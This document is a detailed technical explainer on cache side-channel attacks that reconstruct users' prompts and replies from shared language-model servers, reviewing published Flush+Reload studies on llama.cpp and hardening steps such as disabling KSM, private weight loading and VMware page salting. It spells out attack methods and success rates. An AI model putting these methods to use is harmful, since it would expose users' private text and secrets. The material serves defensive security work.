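# Defending Shared Language-Model Servers Against Cache Side Channels: Ending Page Sharing, Dummy Memory Accesses and the Alternatives

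## How a shared processor cache can reveal what a language model reads and writes

A language model running on a shared machine leaves traces in the processor's caches that show which memory locations it has just used, and some of those locations correspond to particular words. The defences are meant to stop other software on the machine, and in some settings the machine's operator, from using those traces to reconstruct the text that a user sent to the model or received from it.

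This kind of leak is called a side channel, meaning that information escapes through a by-product of computing, here the time a memory read takes, rather than through the program's output. Cryptographers encountered the problem first. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the leak in language models to one in the AES cipher. Faster implementations of AES look up values in precomputed tables, and the entries they read depend on the secret key, just as the entries a language model reads depend on the text.

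### Caches, lines and pages

A processor works much faster than main memory can deliver data, so it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small banks of fast memory on the chip. *FLUSH+RELOAD* (Yarom and Falkner, 2014) uses the Intel Core i5-3470 as an example. Each of its four cores has 64 KB of first-level (L1) cache, half for data and half for instructions, and a 256 KB second-level cache. All four cores, and therefore the programs running on them, share a 6 MB third-level cache, which is the last-level cache. Many processors also let two programs run on the same core at once (simultaneous multithreading), and those two share the core's L1 cache as well.

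Caches load and evict data in cache lines, which are 64 bytes long on common processors. A line's address determines which cache set, a small group of slots, must hold it. The L1 data cache of the i5-3470 has 64 sets of eight slots each. When a ninth line arrives for a full set, the cache must evict one of the eight already there.

If the data a program wants is in a cache, the read is a quick one, called a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and the processor has to fetch the data from main memory. Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, measured about 100 processor cycles for a hit and about 370 for a miss. A program can therefore tell fairly reliably whether data was already in a cache by timing its own read of it.

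The operating system manages memory in larger units called pages, usually 4 KiB, or 64 cache lines. Each process has its own set of addresses, which the system maps to physical pages. To save memory, the system often maps addresses in different processes to the same physical page. This sharing happens in two ways. Processes that map the same file, such as a program library or a file of model weights, normally share one in-memory copy, which the system keeps in its page cache. The system can also search memory for pages with identical content and merge them, which is called page deduplication. Linux's version is kernel same-page merging (KSM). Sharing through file mapping is common for models. According to Debian's manual page, llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own hardware, maps the model file into memory by default.

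Operating systems have long treated page sharing as safe because of copy-on-write. When a process tries to change a shared page, the system first gives it a private copy, so no process can alter what another reads. But copy-on-write does not stop processes from detecting each other's reads, because reading a shared page brings a line of it into the cache, and every other process that has the page can find out that the line is there.

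### Two ways to watch a cache

Flush+Reload exploits this. The attacker's program uses an ordinary processor instruction to evict one line of a shared page from all cache levels. It then waits a moment and times how long it takes to read the line. The read is fast if another program fetched the line in the meantime and slow if none did. The attacker needs no special privileges, and its program can run on a different core from the victim's because the cores share the last-level cache. Yarom and Falkner tested the method on GnuPG, an encryption program, using laboratory machines that were otherwise idle. From a single signing or decryption, they recovered on average 98.7% of the secret key's bits when both programs ran under one operating system and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines.

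The record that Flush+Reload produces has gaps and false entries. If the victim reads the line while the attacker is reloading it, the attacker misses the access. Longer waits between flushing and reloading make this rarer, but several accesses within one wait look like one. Processors also fetch lines in advance when they predict that a program will need them. The attacker can't distinguish such a prefetch from a real access, because a fast reload shows only that the line was in the cache.

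Prime+Probe does not need shared pages. As *CacheZoom* (2017) describes it, the attacker fills a cache set with its own data, waits for the victim to run, and then times how long it takes to read that data again. If the second reading is slow, the victim has pushed out at least one of the attacker's lines, so it must have used an address that belongs to that set. Because the attacker touches only its own memory, the method also works on data that the victim creates while running, and it does not depend on any particular feature of the operating system, as *RELOAD+REFRESH* (2019) points out. *RELOAD+REFRESH* also cites researchers who used the method to retrieve an RSA key in Amazon's EC2 cloud.

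Flush+Reload needs a shared page and distinguishes single cache lines, while Prime+Probe needs no sharing but distinguishes only cache sets, each of which serves a very large group of addresses. Nearly every comparison between defences depends on this difference. According to *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026), more than 100 million addresses fall to each set of a 64-set L1 cache on a machine with 8 GB of memory. That is about two million different cache lines. If the 128,000 tokens of a model such as Llama 3 were spread evenly over the 64 sets, knowing which set the victim used would still leave about 2,000 candidate tokens. An attacker who loses access to shared pages can still use Prime+Probe, as *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) notes, but the evidence is much less precise, and the attacker has to supplement it with other information, such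 as the regularities of language.

### One token's path through a server

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. A prompt becomes a series of token numbers, the model computes the next number, and the server converts that number back into text. Three of the steps look up an entry in a table at a position that depends on the token.

*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the word "BPE" through the first stage, a tokenizer of the most common type, which uses byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer puts a mark in front of the word to stand for the space, splits the result into single characters and looks each one up in a vocabulary table. A second table lists the pairs it may join and gives each a rank, and the tokenizer always joins the pair with the lowest rank first. Here the mark and "B" form a pair with rank 426, and "P" and "E" form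 a pair with rank 1687. The tokenizer stops when it can join no more pairs, which leaves two tokens. Each step reads a table entry, and the entries stay at the same addresses for as long as the server process runs. Some tokenizers randomize the order of their tables at startup, but that order stays fixed until the next restart.

Next comes the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token. The model cannot compute with the bare token number, so it fetches the row. Finding the row is simple arithmetic:

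address of the row = start of the table + token number × length of a row

If each row of the embedding table holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, it takes up 8 KiB, or 128 cache lines, and a table for 128,000 tokens takes up about 1 GB. With rows of this size, no two tokens share a cache line, so a single line is enough to identify the token. This makes a shared embedding table well suited to Flush+Reload.

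The rows then pass through the model's layers, which consist mostly of matrix multiplications. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the server picks a token. The detokenizer then uses the token's number to look up its text. Weiss and colleagues describe llama.cpp's lookup table as a plain array indexed by token number; Hugging Face's widely used library has a hash map instead. Servers usually do this lookup right after generating each token, so that the user can watch the reply appear.

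Meanwhile, the chosen number goes back into the model, which needs it to compute the next token. Because it is already a number, it skips the tokenizer and goes straight to the embedding table. Reads of the embedding table therefore relate to both the prompt and the reply, while the tokenizer's lookups relate to the prompt and the detokenizer's lookups relate to the reply.

Gao and colleagues explain that a model takes in a prompt's tokens in batches and processes them in parallel, so an observer of the embedding table sees them in scrambled order. But the model generates the reply's tokens one at a time, in sequence.

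| Step | What the code looks up | Where it normally runs | Text at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Entries for characters and pairs | CPU | Prompt |
| Embedding | One row per token | CPU in many local programs, GPU in others | Prompt and reply |
| Model layers | Nothing indexed by token, in a dense model | GPU where there is one | None directly |
| Detokenizer | One entry per token | CPU | Reply |

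The CPU attacks cannot probe a separate graphics card (GPU), which has its own memory and caches, so it matters which steps run on the main processor (CPU) and which on the GPU. For most steps the division is clear. In vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, one process tokenizes the requests while separate GPU workers load the weights and run the model, according to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*. Red Hat's *vLLM V1* (2025) lists tokenization and detokenization among the CPU's tasks and notes that their share of the total time grows as GPUs get faster, with a small model on an Nvidia H100 taking as little as five milliseconds per step.

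Sources disagree about where the embedding table is kept. Weiss and colleagues write that it stays on the GPU whenever the whole model fits there, as is common when people run models locally. Gao and colleagues tested ten programs for local use with their default settings and a GPU doing the main work, and could still observe the embedding lookups of nine through the CPU's caches. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers, which does the lookup on the GPU. The test deserves more weight than the general remark, at least for those nine programs in their early 2025 versions. People running a server therefore can't assume that the embedding table is on the GPU just because the model runs there.

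### Why a lookup exposes its index and a dense multiplication does not

Embedding is, on paper, a matrix multiplication too. One writes the token *t* as a list *x* with one position for every token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at position *t*. The embedding is then the sum of all the rows *w*, each multiplied by its entry in the list:

*x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ = *w*ₜ

A program that did this multiplication in full would read the entire table for each token, 1 GB in the example above, and multiply every row but one by zero. It would read the same addresses in the same order for every token, so an observer of the cache would learn only that the program had embedded a token. Reading the whole table is wasteful, so programmers instead fetch row *t* directly. This gives the same result and reads only 8 KiB, but the address of the read now depends on *t*.

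The layers of a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, resemble the wasteful version. The token changes the numbers being multiplied but not the sequence of memory reads. Lee and colleagues draw the same contrast between the layers' matrix arithmetic, which has no branches, and the tokenizer, which consists almost entirely of branches and table lookups.

Matrix multiplication is protected from this leak only while it stays dense, and there is a strong commercial reason to make it less so, since skipping work saves money. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice depends on the token. Weiss and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred prompts and reconstructed replies from this routing. Other systems exploit sparsity by skipping the parts of a calculation that would contribute little or nothing, and *SparSEEty* (2026)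 deals with token extraction from such servers.

### Three observers

How much an attacker can see depends on where the attacker's code runs. Ordinary isolation between programs does not remove the problem, because it controls which memory each program can read or write but still lets programs share the cache. *The Spy in the Sandbox* (2015) makes this point about sandboxes, virtual memory and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines).

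The nearest observer is an unprivileged process on the same operating system or in a container, which is an isolated group of processes that still uses the host's operating system kernel. Gao and colleagues assume the attacker is a user-installed application with no special rights beyond read access to the model file. Such a process can obtain shared pages by mapping a file that the victim also maps. It can also use Prime+Probe, including on the L1 cache if it runs on the same core as the victim. Two containers share a model's pages only if both can reach the same underlying file or if the system merges identical pages.

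A tenant in another virtual machine runs its own operating system and usually shares no files with the victim, so it gets shared pages only where the hypervisor creates them, typically by deduplication. Yarom and Falkner's experiment across virtual machines shows that these pages can be enough for an attack. Where the hypervisor does not merge pages, the tenant can still use Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, which gives only a coarse view of the victim's memory accesses. In both cases, the tenant must be on the same physical machine as the victim.

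The operator of the machine controls the hypervisor and the host's operating system. On an ordinary server, the operator can read the model's memory directly and doesn't need a side channel. The operator does need one when the model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the operator. Cloud companies have begun to run language models in these virtual machines so that customers need not trust the provider with their prompts. But the encryption doesn't hide the pattern of memory addresses that a program uses, and Lee and colleagues stress that the tokenizer's lookups therefore remain observable.

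The operator also has better tools than the other two. An operating system can have the processor notify it, through a page fault, when a program touches a given page. *LAORAM* (2021), a paper on protecting embedding tables, describes how an operating system could combine page faults with cache observation to follow accesses to a table line by line. An operator can therefore see accesses to single cache lines without sharing any page with the victim, so ending page sharing alone gives no protection against the operator.

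## Attacks that read shared model pages

In 2025 two research groups showed that Flush+Reload works on a language model's embedding table. Both attacked llama.cpp on a machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. The attacker's program read the same model file as the victim's, so the two programs shared the table's pages. The file's format is public, so the attacker can work out where each token's row begins.

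The studies differ mainly in how much of the vocabulary the attacker watched. Adiletta and Sunar watched a few hundred tokens at a time and recovered fragments, while Gao and colleagues watched every token and recovered nearly complete replies.

### A few hundred tokens at a time

Adiletta and Sunar used an Intel Comet Lake server processor and an Nvidia 2070S. Their attacking program ran on a neighbouring core and repeatedly went through a list of tokens, checking one cache line for each. With only five tokens on the list, the program returns to each one quickly and misses little, but nearly everything the model writes is off the list. With a thousand, a full round takes so long that the large amount of data the model moves through the cache pushes out many of the embedding-row lines before the program checks them again. Adiletta and Sunar found that about 200 tokens was the best compromise.

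Part of this design came from a preliminary test on a small model with 100 million parameters. For every extra 100 microseconds the program spent handling a hit, it missed roughly another 5% of the tokens. The researchers chose the 200 tokens on the program's list from a reply they already knew. The result therefore measures how reliably the program detects a token on its list, not how much an attacker would learn about an unknown reply.

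Adiletta and Sunar's first real target was an API key, a secret string that a program uses to identify itself to an online service. In their scenario, a user pastes a key into a prompt and asks for code, and the model copies the key into its reply. The keys were UUIDs, which are 36-character strings of hexadecimal digits and hyphens. They are easier to recover than English text, even though they are mostly random, because they use only a small part of the model's vocabulary. Adiletta and Sunar generated 100,000 UUIDs to find the most common tokens, then checked the list against another 100,000. The 250 most common tokens covered 86.3% of a key on average.

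The attack recovered about 80% to 90% of a key in a single pass, but recovering all of it took much longer. The table shows the number of interactions, meaning exchanges with the model in which the key appears. It omits the first half of the key, which took only one interaction at every list length.

| Tokens watched | Interactions for 80% of the key | Interactions for the whole key | Tokens watched × interactions for the whole key |
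|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 66 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 4 | 33 | 3,300 |
| 200 | 1 | 18 | 3,600 |
| 250 | 1 | 15 | 3,750 |
| 300 | 1 | 12 | 3,600 |
| 350 | 2 | 12 | 4,200 |
| 400 | 2 | 9 | 3,600 |

With 250 tokens on the list, one interaction recovered 80% of the key, but recovering all of it took 15 interactions, because every piece of the key must be on the list. If a key splits into 25 tokens and each has an 86.3% chance of being on the list, the chance that all 25 are on it is 0.863²⁵, or about 2.5%. Adiletta and Sunar counted the keys they had generated and found that the list fully covered 1.4% of them. A list of 1,250 tokens would raise that share to 83.4%, but the program cannot check that many before the cache evicts them.

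The attacker therefore has to wait for the key to appear again and look for the missing pieces among less common tokens. The product in the last column stays between 3,300 and 4,200 regardless of the list's length, as expected if the attacker had to try a few thousand candidates before finding the rarest piece. Even Adiletta and Sunar's fastest configuration needed nine appearances of a key, although they had suggested that two or three could bring the chance of full recovery close to 100%.

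If someone pastes a key once, the attacker would thus recover most of it, but not enough to use it as it stands. A programmer who uses the same key throughout a long session is in more danger, because each repetition gives the attacker another chance to recover it.

In their test on English text, Adiletta and Sunar recovered up to 40% of the tokens, but probably a good deal less than 40% of the content. They put several questions from the website Quora to Llama 3.1 8B, each of them once. For their list they took the most frequent words in a collection of film dialogue, and they varied its length from 50 to 650 tokens. Lists of 150 to 250 tokens gave the best results. The most frequent English words are ones like "the", "and" and "to". Names, illnesses and most other words that would reveal what a conversation was about are too rare to make the list. Adiletta and Sunar argue that the list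 still captured a good part of what the user was asking, but they did not measure how much of the meaning anyone could work out from the recovered words.

### The whole vocabulary

Gao and colleagues' program checked one cache line for every token in the vocabulary, so it could detect rare words as easily as common ones. They ran their main tests on an Intel 13900K desktop processor with an Nvidia 3060. The tests covered five models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3.5, and used 9,365 prompts from five public collections. The attack worked without sending anything to the model or studying the victim's machine beforehand.

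The attacker sees a reply's tokens in order, but with some missing and some false ones mixed in. Gao and colleagues used the steady rhythm of generation to filter out false hits, and fine-tuned a language model to repair the text. They then compared the repaired text with the original. Identical texts score 100%, and each character that must be inserted, deleted or replaced lowers the score. Replies averaged 94.8%, and the worst combination of model and prompt collection reached 87.7%. Most of this accuracy came directly from the cache, as the score fell by about ten percentage points when the researchers left out the repair model and just joined the observed tokens.

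Prompts averaged 82.7%. They are harder to reconstruct because the attacker sees their tokens in scrambled order. The number of possible orders grows extremely fast with length, and even ten tokens can be arranged in more than three million ways. A second fine-tuned language model ordered the tokens using the recovered reply as a guide, since replies often repeat part of the prompt.

Gao and colleagues presented a later version of the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It restates these averages as error rates, 5.2% for replies and 17.3% for prompts.

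However, the 82.7% average for prompts comes mostly from short ones, with a mean length of 24 tokens, or about a sentence or two. In SQuAD2, one of the five collections, prompts ran to roughly 180 to 210 tokens, and similarity fell to 34.4% for Gemma 2 and 32.2% for Phi-3.5. SQuAD2 supplied only 277 of the 9,365 prompts, so it hardly affects the average. Weighting the five collections equally would give Gemma 2 an average of about 72%. Prompts on a working server often include long instructions or whole documents, and their exact wording is probably much harder to recover than the 82.7% average indicates.

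An attacker may not need the exact wording. Gao and colleagues also used a language model to compare the meaning of the reconstructed texts with that of the originals. They measured cosine similarity, which reaches 100% when the model treats two texts as equivalent. The average was 98.7% for replies and 98.0% for prompts (the abstract swaps these figures). The researchers also asked 100 people whether reconstructed sentences revealed the private content of the originals. A majority thought so when the score was above 77%, so the researchers counted every reconstruction above that threshold as a success. By this standard, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of all prompts and at least 96.4% of long ones.

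This standard is too generous to show how much the prompt's own lookups leak. Gao and colleagues repeated the reconstruction of prompts with parts of the attack removed, this time with Llama 3.1 as the model that does the reconstructing:

| What the attacker used to reconstruct the prompt | Character-level similarity | Counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's scrambled tokens, with no language model | 29.8% | 29.3% |
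| The recovered reply and a language model | 55.2% | 95.8% |
| The prompt's scrambled tokens and a language model | about 59% | not given |
| All three | 76.2% | 99.7% |

In the second row, an attacker who never observes the prompt, and only guesses at it from the reply, already has a success rate of 95.8%. The reply reveals the topic, so a defence that hid only the prompt's lookups would leave much of the prompt's subject exposed. The prompt's lookups mainly add particular words, but these can be the most sensitive part. In one of the examples that Gao and colleagues print, the attack recovered the name "freddy krueger", which was not in their training data.

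Gao and colleagues tested ten local programs using only 20 prompts. The attack worked on nine of them with a GPU and on all ten when the model ran on the CPU. With llama.cpp as the victim, it also worked under Windows 11, in a Debian container and on two other Intel desktop processors. Storing the embedding table at a different numerical precision made little difference.

The two studies leave open important cases for shared servers. Adiletta and Sunar are concerned with cloud customers, but their attacker and victim were two processes under one operating system. Gao and colleagues did not try the attack between virtual machines either. Neither group reports results for AMD processors. Both measured one conversation at a time, whereas a busy server processes many users' requests together, so an attacker observing the embedding table would see tokens from several replies mixed up. Neither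 study shows how well an attacker could separate them. The tests therefore prove a danger to someone running a model on a personal computer or a lightly used workstation, but a danger to customers of a large service is only plausible.

### Why the CPU's cache shows the lookups when a GPU runs the model

In both studies a GPU did most of the computing, and the attacker could observe only the CPU's caches. The two groups give different explanations for why the attack still worked, which matters to anyone who hopes to stop it by changing how the GPU is used.

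Adiletta and Sunar suspect that the cause is unified memory, a feature of Nvidia's CUDA software that lets the CPU and the GPU use the same data without the programmer copying it between them. They think the GPU looks up the embedding row, but the system keeps a synchronized copy of the table in the CPU's memory, where the lookup becomes visible. They report no experiment that tests this explanation.

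The synchronization explanation does not make clear why a read on the GPU should bring a line into the CPU's cache. Synchronization makes sure that both processors see the same values, but the embedding table does not change while the model is running, so there is nothing to synchronize after a lookup. The Nvidia 2070S is also a separate graphics card, and Gao and colleagues point out that the hardware does not keep such a card's caches consistent with the CPU's.

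Their own, simpler explanation is that the CPU does the embedding lookup itself. Programs for local use leave this step on the CPU by default, even when they send the other layers to the GPU, because fetching a row takes hardly any computing and the table would take up scarce GPU memory. The attacker therefore sees an ordinary memory read by a CPU program.

Alcpz (2024), in *sycl : offload of get_rows set to false*, proposed reversing a change that moved embedding-table lookups to the GPU in one version of llama.cpp. On an Nvidia A100, the program processed prompts at about 1,340 tokens per second with the lookups on the GPU and at about 5,780 with the change reversed. It generated replies at nearly the same speed in both cases. Another developer, slaren, explained that the change made the program copy the whole embedding table to the GPU's memory, which was "almost never worth it" for an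 operation that the CPU can do with so little work. The project accepted the reversal in November 2024.

That discussion concerned the version of llama.cpp built on SYCL, an alternative to CUDA, but the rule seems to be general. According to *Model Loading* (2026), an AI-generated guide to the program's source code, the embedding table stays on the CPU even when the user sends every other layer to the GPU. The guide quotes a comment by the programmers that there is "very little benefit to offloading the input layer", followed by the line of code that assigns this layer to the CPU. An AI-generated guide is weak evidence by itself, but this one agrees with what the developers wrote and with what Gao and colleagues observed.

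The evidence clearly favours Gao and colleagues' account. It fits the developers' statements and explains why their attack failed on the one program that did its lookups on the GPU. It also explains Adiletta and Sunar's experiment, which used llama.cpp too, so unified memory is not needed to explain either result.

Later researchers have nevertheless repeated the suspicion as fact. Weiss and colleagues write that one attack depends on unified memory and the other on moving layers to the CPU, and they call some of these conditions rare. If the CPU does the lookup in both cases, both attacks depend on that lookup, which is the default in most of the programs that Gao and colleagues tested. Neither switching off unified memory nor buying a GPU large enough to hold the entire model would then stop either attack, as long as the program still does the lookup on the CPU.

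### The countermeasures that Adiletta and Sunar propose

Adiletta and Sunar list possible defences at the end of their paper. The model could make dummy reads of random rows in the embedding table, so that an attacker cannot tell which lookups are real. It could also access the table in the same way for every token, as some cryptographic software does with its own tables. The operator could prevent users who don't trust each other from sharing memory pages that contain model weights, divide the cache between them with a hardware feature such as Intel's Cache Allocation Technology, or switch off page deduplication.

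In their conclusion, they single out two of these, writing that disabling page deduplication "or performing random unused token accesses" is "likely necessary" to protect users' privacy on shared machines. The idea that the two measures belong together comes from this sentence, which is a weak basis for a policy. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether an operator should adopt both measures or whether either would do. The measures also work differently. Flush+Reload is impossible without a shared page, whereas dummy accesses still let the attacker observe the table but are meant to make those observations confusing.

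The recommendation also fits poorly with the section on countermeasures a page earlier, where Adiletta and Sunar say that disabling deduplication would significantly improve security in public clouds but is "generally not recommended" because it reduces performance. The two statements could both hold, since a measure that reduces performance may still be necessary. But to decide whether to disable deduplication, an operator would need to know how much performance it takes away and how much leakage it prevents, and Adiletta and Sunar give neither figure. They tested none of the defences they list. They also do not say how many dummy accesses the model should make for each real lookup, noting only that the additional reads would slow it down.

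A more basic problem with the advice on deduplication is that Adiletta and Sunar do not seem to have used deduplication in their experiments. They explain how merging identical pages can give an attacker the shared memory that Flush+Reload requires, but they describe no step in the attack where the system finds and merges pages. The attacking program times its reads at calculated positions in the same model file that llama.cpp is reading. In an early experiment without the language model, they had two processes read one file and got the same kind of result. Since llama.cpp maps its model file into memory by default, the shared pages almost certainly came from the operating system's page cache, which would have supplied them whether deduplication was on or off.

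Gao and colleagues' program mapped the model file, and they state that deduplication is unnecessary when the victim maps it too. They mention deduplication only as a fallback for the rare program that loads its model another way. Their first listed defence is therefore to stop llama.cpp and similar programs from mapping the file, and they measured the overhead of doing so. They add that this would not remove any sharing created by deduplication.

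Turning off deduplication would therefore not have affected Gao and colleagues' attack, and almost certainly not Adiletta and Sunar's either. To block the route they used, an operator would have to deny the attacker's program access to the model file or have the victim load the weights into private memory.

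## Ending page sharing: which switch closes which route, and what it costs

Flush+Reload stops working on the embedding table once the attacker and the victim share no physical page of it. Linux has no single setting that guarantees this, because programs can share pages by several routes, each with its own switch. The kernel may merge identical private pages. Programs that map the same model file share it through the page cache, and so do containers and some virtual machines when the host gives them one file.

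### How KSM merges pages

Kernel developers added KSM to Linux in version 2.6.32, to fit more virtual machines into a host's memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Samepage Merging* page, it works as follows:

1. A program registers parts of its memory as candidates for merging. KSM ignores memory that no program has registered.
2. A background thread called ksmd scans the registered pages in small batches and sleeps between them.
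3. The thread looks for pages with identical content. It sets aside pages that change too quickly, and in later scans it often skips pages that it has failed to match before.
4. When it finds identical pages, it makes all the programs concerned use a single write-protected page and frees the others.
5. If a program later writes to that page, the kernel first gives it a private copy.

Model weights are ideal for this process because they do not change after loading. By default, ksmd scans 100 pages and then sleeps for 20 milliseconds, so it covers at most 5,000 pages, or about 20 MB, per second. An 8.5 GB model fills about 2.1 million pages, so ksmd would need around seven minutes to scan one copy. That delay hardly protects a server that runs for days, and operators can shorten it by making ksmd scan faster.

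According to the same documentation, KSM "only merges anonymous (private) pages, never pagecache (file) pages". A program fills anonymous pages itself, and they have no file behind them. Switching KSM off therefore has no effect when the attacker and the victim are processes under one operating system that map the same model file.

The same rule has a different effect between virtual machines. A guest that maps a model file keeps it in its own page cache, but the host treats all of the guest's ordinary memory as private memory of the hypervisor's process. The host's KSM can therefore merge the model pages of two guests, even though they are file pages inside each guest. KSM compares only content, so two tenants who download the same public model separately can end up sharing its pages. KSM is therefore the most important switch for tenants in separate virtual machines.

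### Switching KSM off and separating merged pages

An administrator controls KSM through a setting called `run`. The value 1 starts ksmd, and 0 stops it but leaves merged pages as they are. Every write to a merged page separates one copy, but a model server never writes to its weights, so weight pages merged before the change would stay shared for as long as the server runs. To end the sharing, the administrator has to set `run` to 2, which stops ksmd and separates the merged pages.

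Separating merged pages takes memory that the host may not have. If KSM has merged three copies of an 8.5 GB model into one, separating them takes another 17 GB. The Linux kernel documentation warns that a program which withdraws its own memory from KSM may cause such a shortage, and that the kernel will then probably kill processes to free memory. That warning concerns a single program's request, but choosing 2 separates merged pages across the whole host. It is safer to make the change before any model server starts.

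Afterwards, the administrator can read two counters. `pages_shared` gives the number of merged pages in use, and `pages_sharing` gives the number of additional places that use them. Both should stay at zero. These counters are better evidence than the status of a service. Red Hat's older guide *Kernel Same-page Merging (KSM)* says that KSM could share 2,000 pages, or about 8 MB, even when its own service had not started, and that a tuning service called ksmtuned starts and stops merging as the need for memory changes. *Deactivating KSM*, another older Red Hat guide, adds that stopping the two services does not last beyond a restart, so the administrator must also disable them permanently.

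An operator who wants to keep KSM for other workloads can exclude individual guests. Red Hat describes this option, and *kernel samepage merging* (Ebner, 2025) added instructions for it to the documentation of Proxmox VE, a widely used virtualization platform. Excluding the guest that runs the model prevents KSM from merging its pages with anyone else's.

### When several processes map one model file

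For processes under one operating system, the simplest remedy is to switch off memory-mapped loading in the program that runs the model (`--no-mmap` in llama.cpp). The program then copies the weights from the file into its own private memory. The page cache may still hold the file, and an attacker who can read the file can still map it, but the model's lookups now go to the private copy, so watching the file's pages reveals at most that somebody has loaded the model.

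Turning memory mapping off replaces file pages, which KSM never merges, with anonymous pages, which KSM can merge if the program has registered them. An operator who turns it off should therefore also check KSM.

Alternatively, the operator can give each tenant a separate copy of the model file. The page cache keeps separate pages for each file, even if the contents are identical, so each tenant gets its own pages and can still use memory mapping. Hard links and symbolic links don't work, because they are only other names for the same file, and programs that open them still share its pages. The operator must also prevent tenants from reading each other's copies.

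File permissions can close the route without using extra memory, because an attacker who cannot open the model file cannot map it. If tenants use the model only by sending requests to a server, only the server's account needs to read the weights. The system checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a program that has already mapped the file keeps its pages after the operator tightens the permissions. The operator should therefore set the permissions before tenants' programs start.

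Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker is an application the user has installed. Ordinary permissions do not help against it, because it runs under the user's account and can usually read whatever the user can. The researchers therefore propose allowing only designated programs to share the pages of the model file. The kernel would authenticate each program for each session using eBPF, a Linux facility that lets administrators attach small checks to kernel operations.

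Gao and colleagues consider this better than private loading because trusted programs could still share one copy. But they did not build or measure it, and they write that local frameworks then lacked such a control. On a server, separate accounts for the model and the tenants already provide most of the benefit.

### Containers and virtual machines that use one file

Containers make it easy to share a model file without noticing. If several containers start from the same image and the image includes the weights, they normally read one underlying file on the host. The same happens when the operator mounts one directory of models into every container. Mounting it read-only prevents tenants from changing the weights but doesn't stop Flush+Reload, which needs only read access. The remedies are the same as for ordinary processes. The simplest are to give each tenant a volume with its own copy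 of the weights, or to use a server that keeps the weights out of the tenants' containers.

Containers built from different images usually share the pages of any layer the images have in common, because the host normally stores such a layer only once. Identical files in separate layers can still take up separate pages. EROFS, a read-only file system that many container hosts can use for images, has begun to change this. Li (2026), in *erofs*, presented a feature that gives files with the same fingerprint a single copy in the page cache. Gao Xiang (2026), in *erofs updates for 7.0-rc1*, submitted it for Linux 7.0, which came out on April 12, 2026 (Corbet, 2026), and recommends it for hosts that run tens of thousands of containers.

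The feature is off unless an administrator enables it with the mount option `inode_share` and names a trusted domain with `domain_id`. Files share pages only within one domain. An operator who puts all tenants in the same domain, perhaps to save memory on program libraries, could create a new route to the model's pages, and switching KSM off would not close it. Giving each tenant a separate domain would close that route.

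Virtual machines can also share a file through the host. Normally a guest keeps what it reads from a virtual disk in its own memory. QEMU's *VirtIO Persistent Memory* describes a virtual device, virtio-pmem, that lets the guest use the host's page cache directly, so the guest doesn't need memory for a second copy. If the host attaches the same file to two guests this way, both can access the same physical pages.

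Before the virtio pmem device became part of Linux, a kernel developer objected in the discussion of Pankaj Gupta's patches, *kvm "virtio pmem" device* (2019), that a guest could use timing to learn which parts of a file the host had in memory, and might be able to push parts out. At Gupta's request, another developer reviewed the problem in *security implications of caching with virtio pmem* (2019) and concluded that some host implementations could leak information, but that better documentation might be enough to deal with this.

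Both were discussing whether a page is in main memory at all, which is a coarser leak than Flush+Reload. Flush+Reload is the greater worry for a model's embedding table, since two guests that share a physical page meet its basic condition. Separate backing files avoid both leaks, as do ordinary virtual disks on a host with KSM off.

| How the pages come to be shared | Does switching KSM off end it? | What ends it | How to check |
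|---|---|---|---|
| The host merges identical private pages, including those of guests | Yes, with the value 2 | KSM off, or the model's guest excluded | `pages_shared` and `pages_sharing` at zero |
| Processes map one model file | No | Private loading, separate copies or no read access for tenants | The file is missing from the server's memory map, or a tenant's account cannot open it |
| Containers use one image or volume | No | A separate copy for each tenant, or weights outside the containers | Compare the physical page numbers that Linux shows to the root user |
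| EROFS images contain files with the same fingerprint | No | A separate domain for each tenant, or the feature off | Read the options with which the host mounted the images |
| Guests use one host file through virtio-pmem | No | Separate files, or ordinary virtual disks | Read each guest's device configuration |

### What the main platforms do by default

Today's platform defaults were set in response to attacks on cryptographic keys. VMware's ESXi hypervisor has its own form of deduplication, called transparent page sharing. Researchers had used Flush+Reload to recover an AES key from a neighbouring virtual machine whose pages the hypervisor had merged with the attacker's. VMware maintains in *Security considerations and disallowing inter-Virtual Machine Transparent Page Sharing* that this requires a highly controlled system with a non-standard configuration, and that the practical danger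 is very small. But in late 2014 it changed the default to disable sharing between virtual machines, in updates to ESXi 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 and in all versions from 6.0 on.

According to VMware's *Additional Transparent Page Sharing management capabilities and new default settings*, which covers versions up to 8.x, each virtual machine has a value called a salt, and ESXi merges two pages only if their contents and salts both match. Under the default setting, `Mem.ShareForceSalting=2`, every machine has a different salt unless the administrator assigns a common one to a group of machines that trust one another. Setting it to 0 restores sharing among all machines.

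The value 1 also enables salting, but it treats every machine without an assigned salt as having the salt 0, so all those machines share pages with one another. An administrator who checks only that salting is on could miss this. A new setting does not affect a running machine until the administrator restarts the machine or moves it to another host and back.

VMware's default leaves two gaps for language models. ESXi still merges identical pages inside a single virtual machine, so different tenants' containers in the same machine could share model pages even if each has its own copy of the file. The second gap is InstantClone, a VMware feature that creates new virtual machines from a running one. The clones always start with the original's physical pages, whatever the page-sharing setting. If a provider loads a model once and then clones the machine for several customers, they would share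 the weights, since nobody writes to them. Loading the model after cloning avoids this.

Deduplication can also leak information without the attacker reading cache lines. Adiletta and Sunar cite earlier researchers who detected whether the system had merged a page and used this to learn another program's memory layout. An attacker who can tell that a page has merged knows that somebody else on the host has a page with the same content. With model weights, that could reveal which model a neighbour is running, though not the text it processes.

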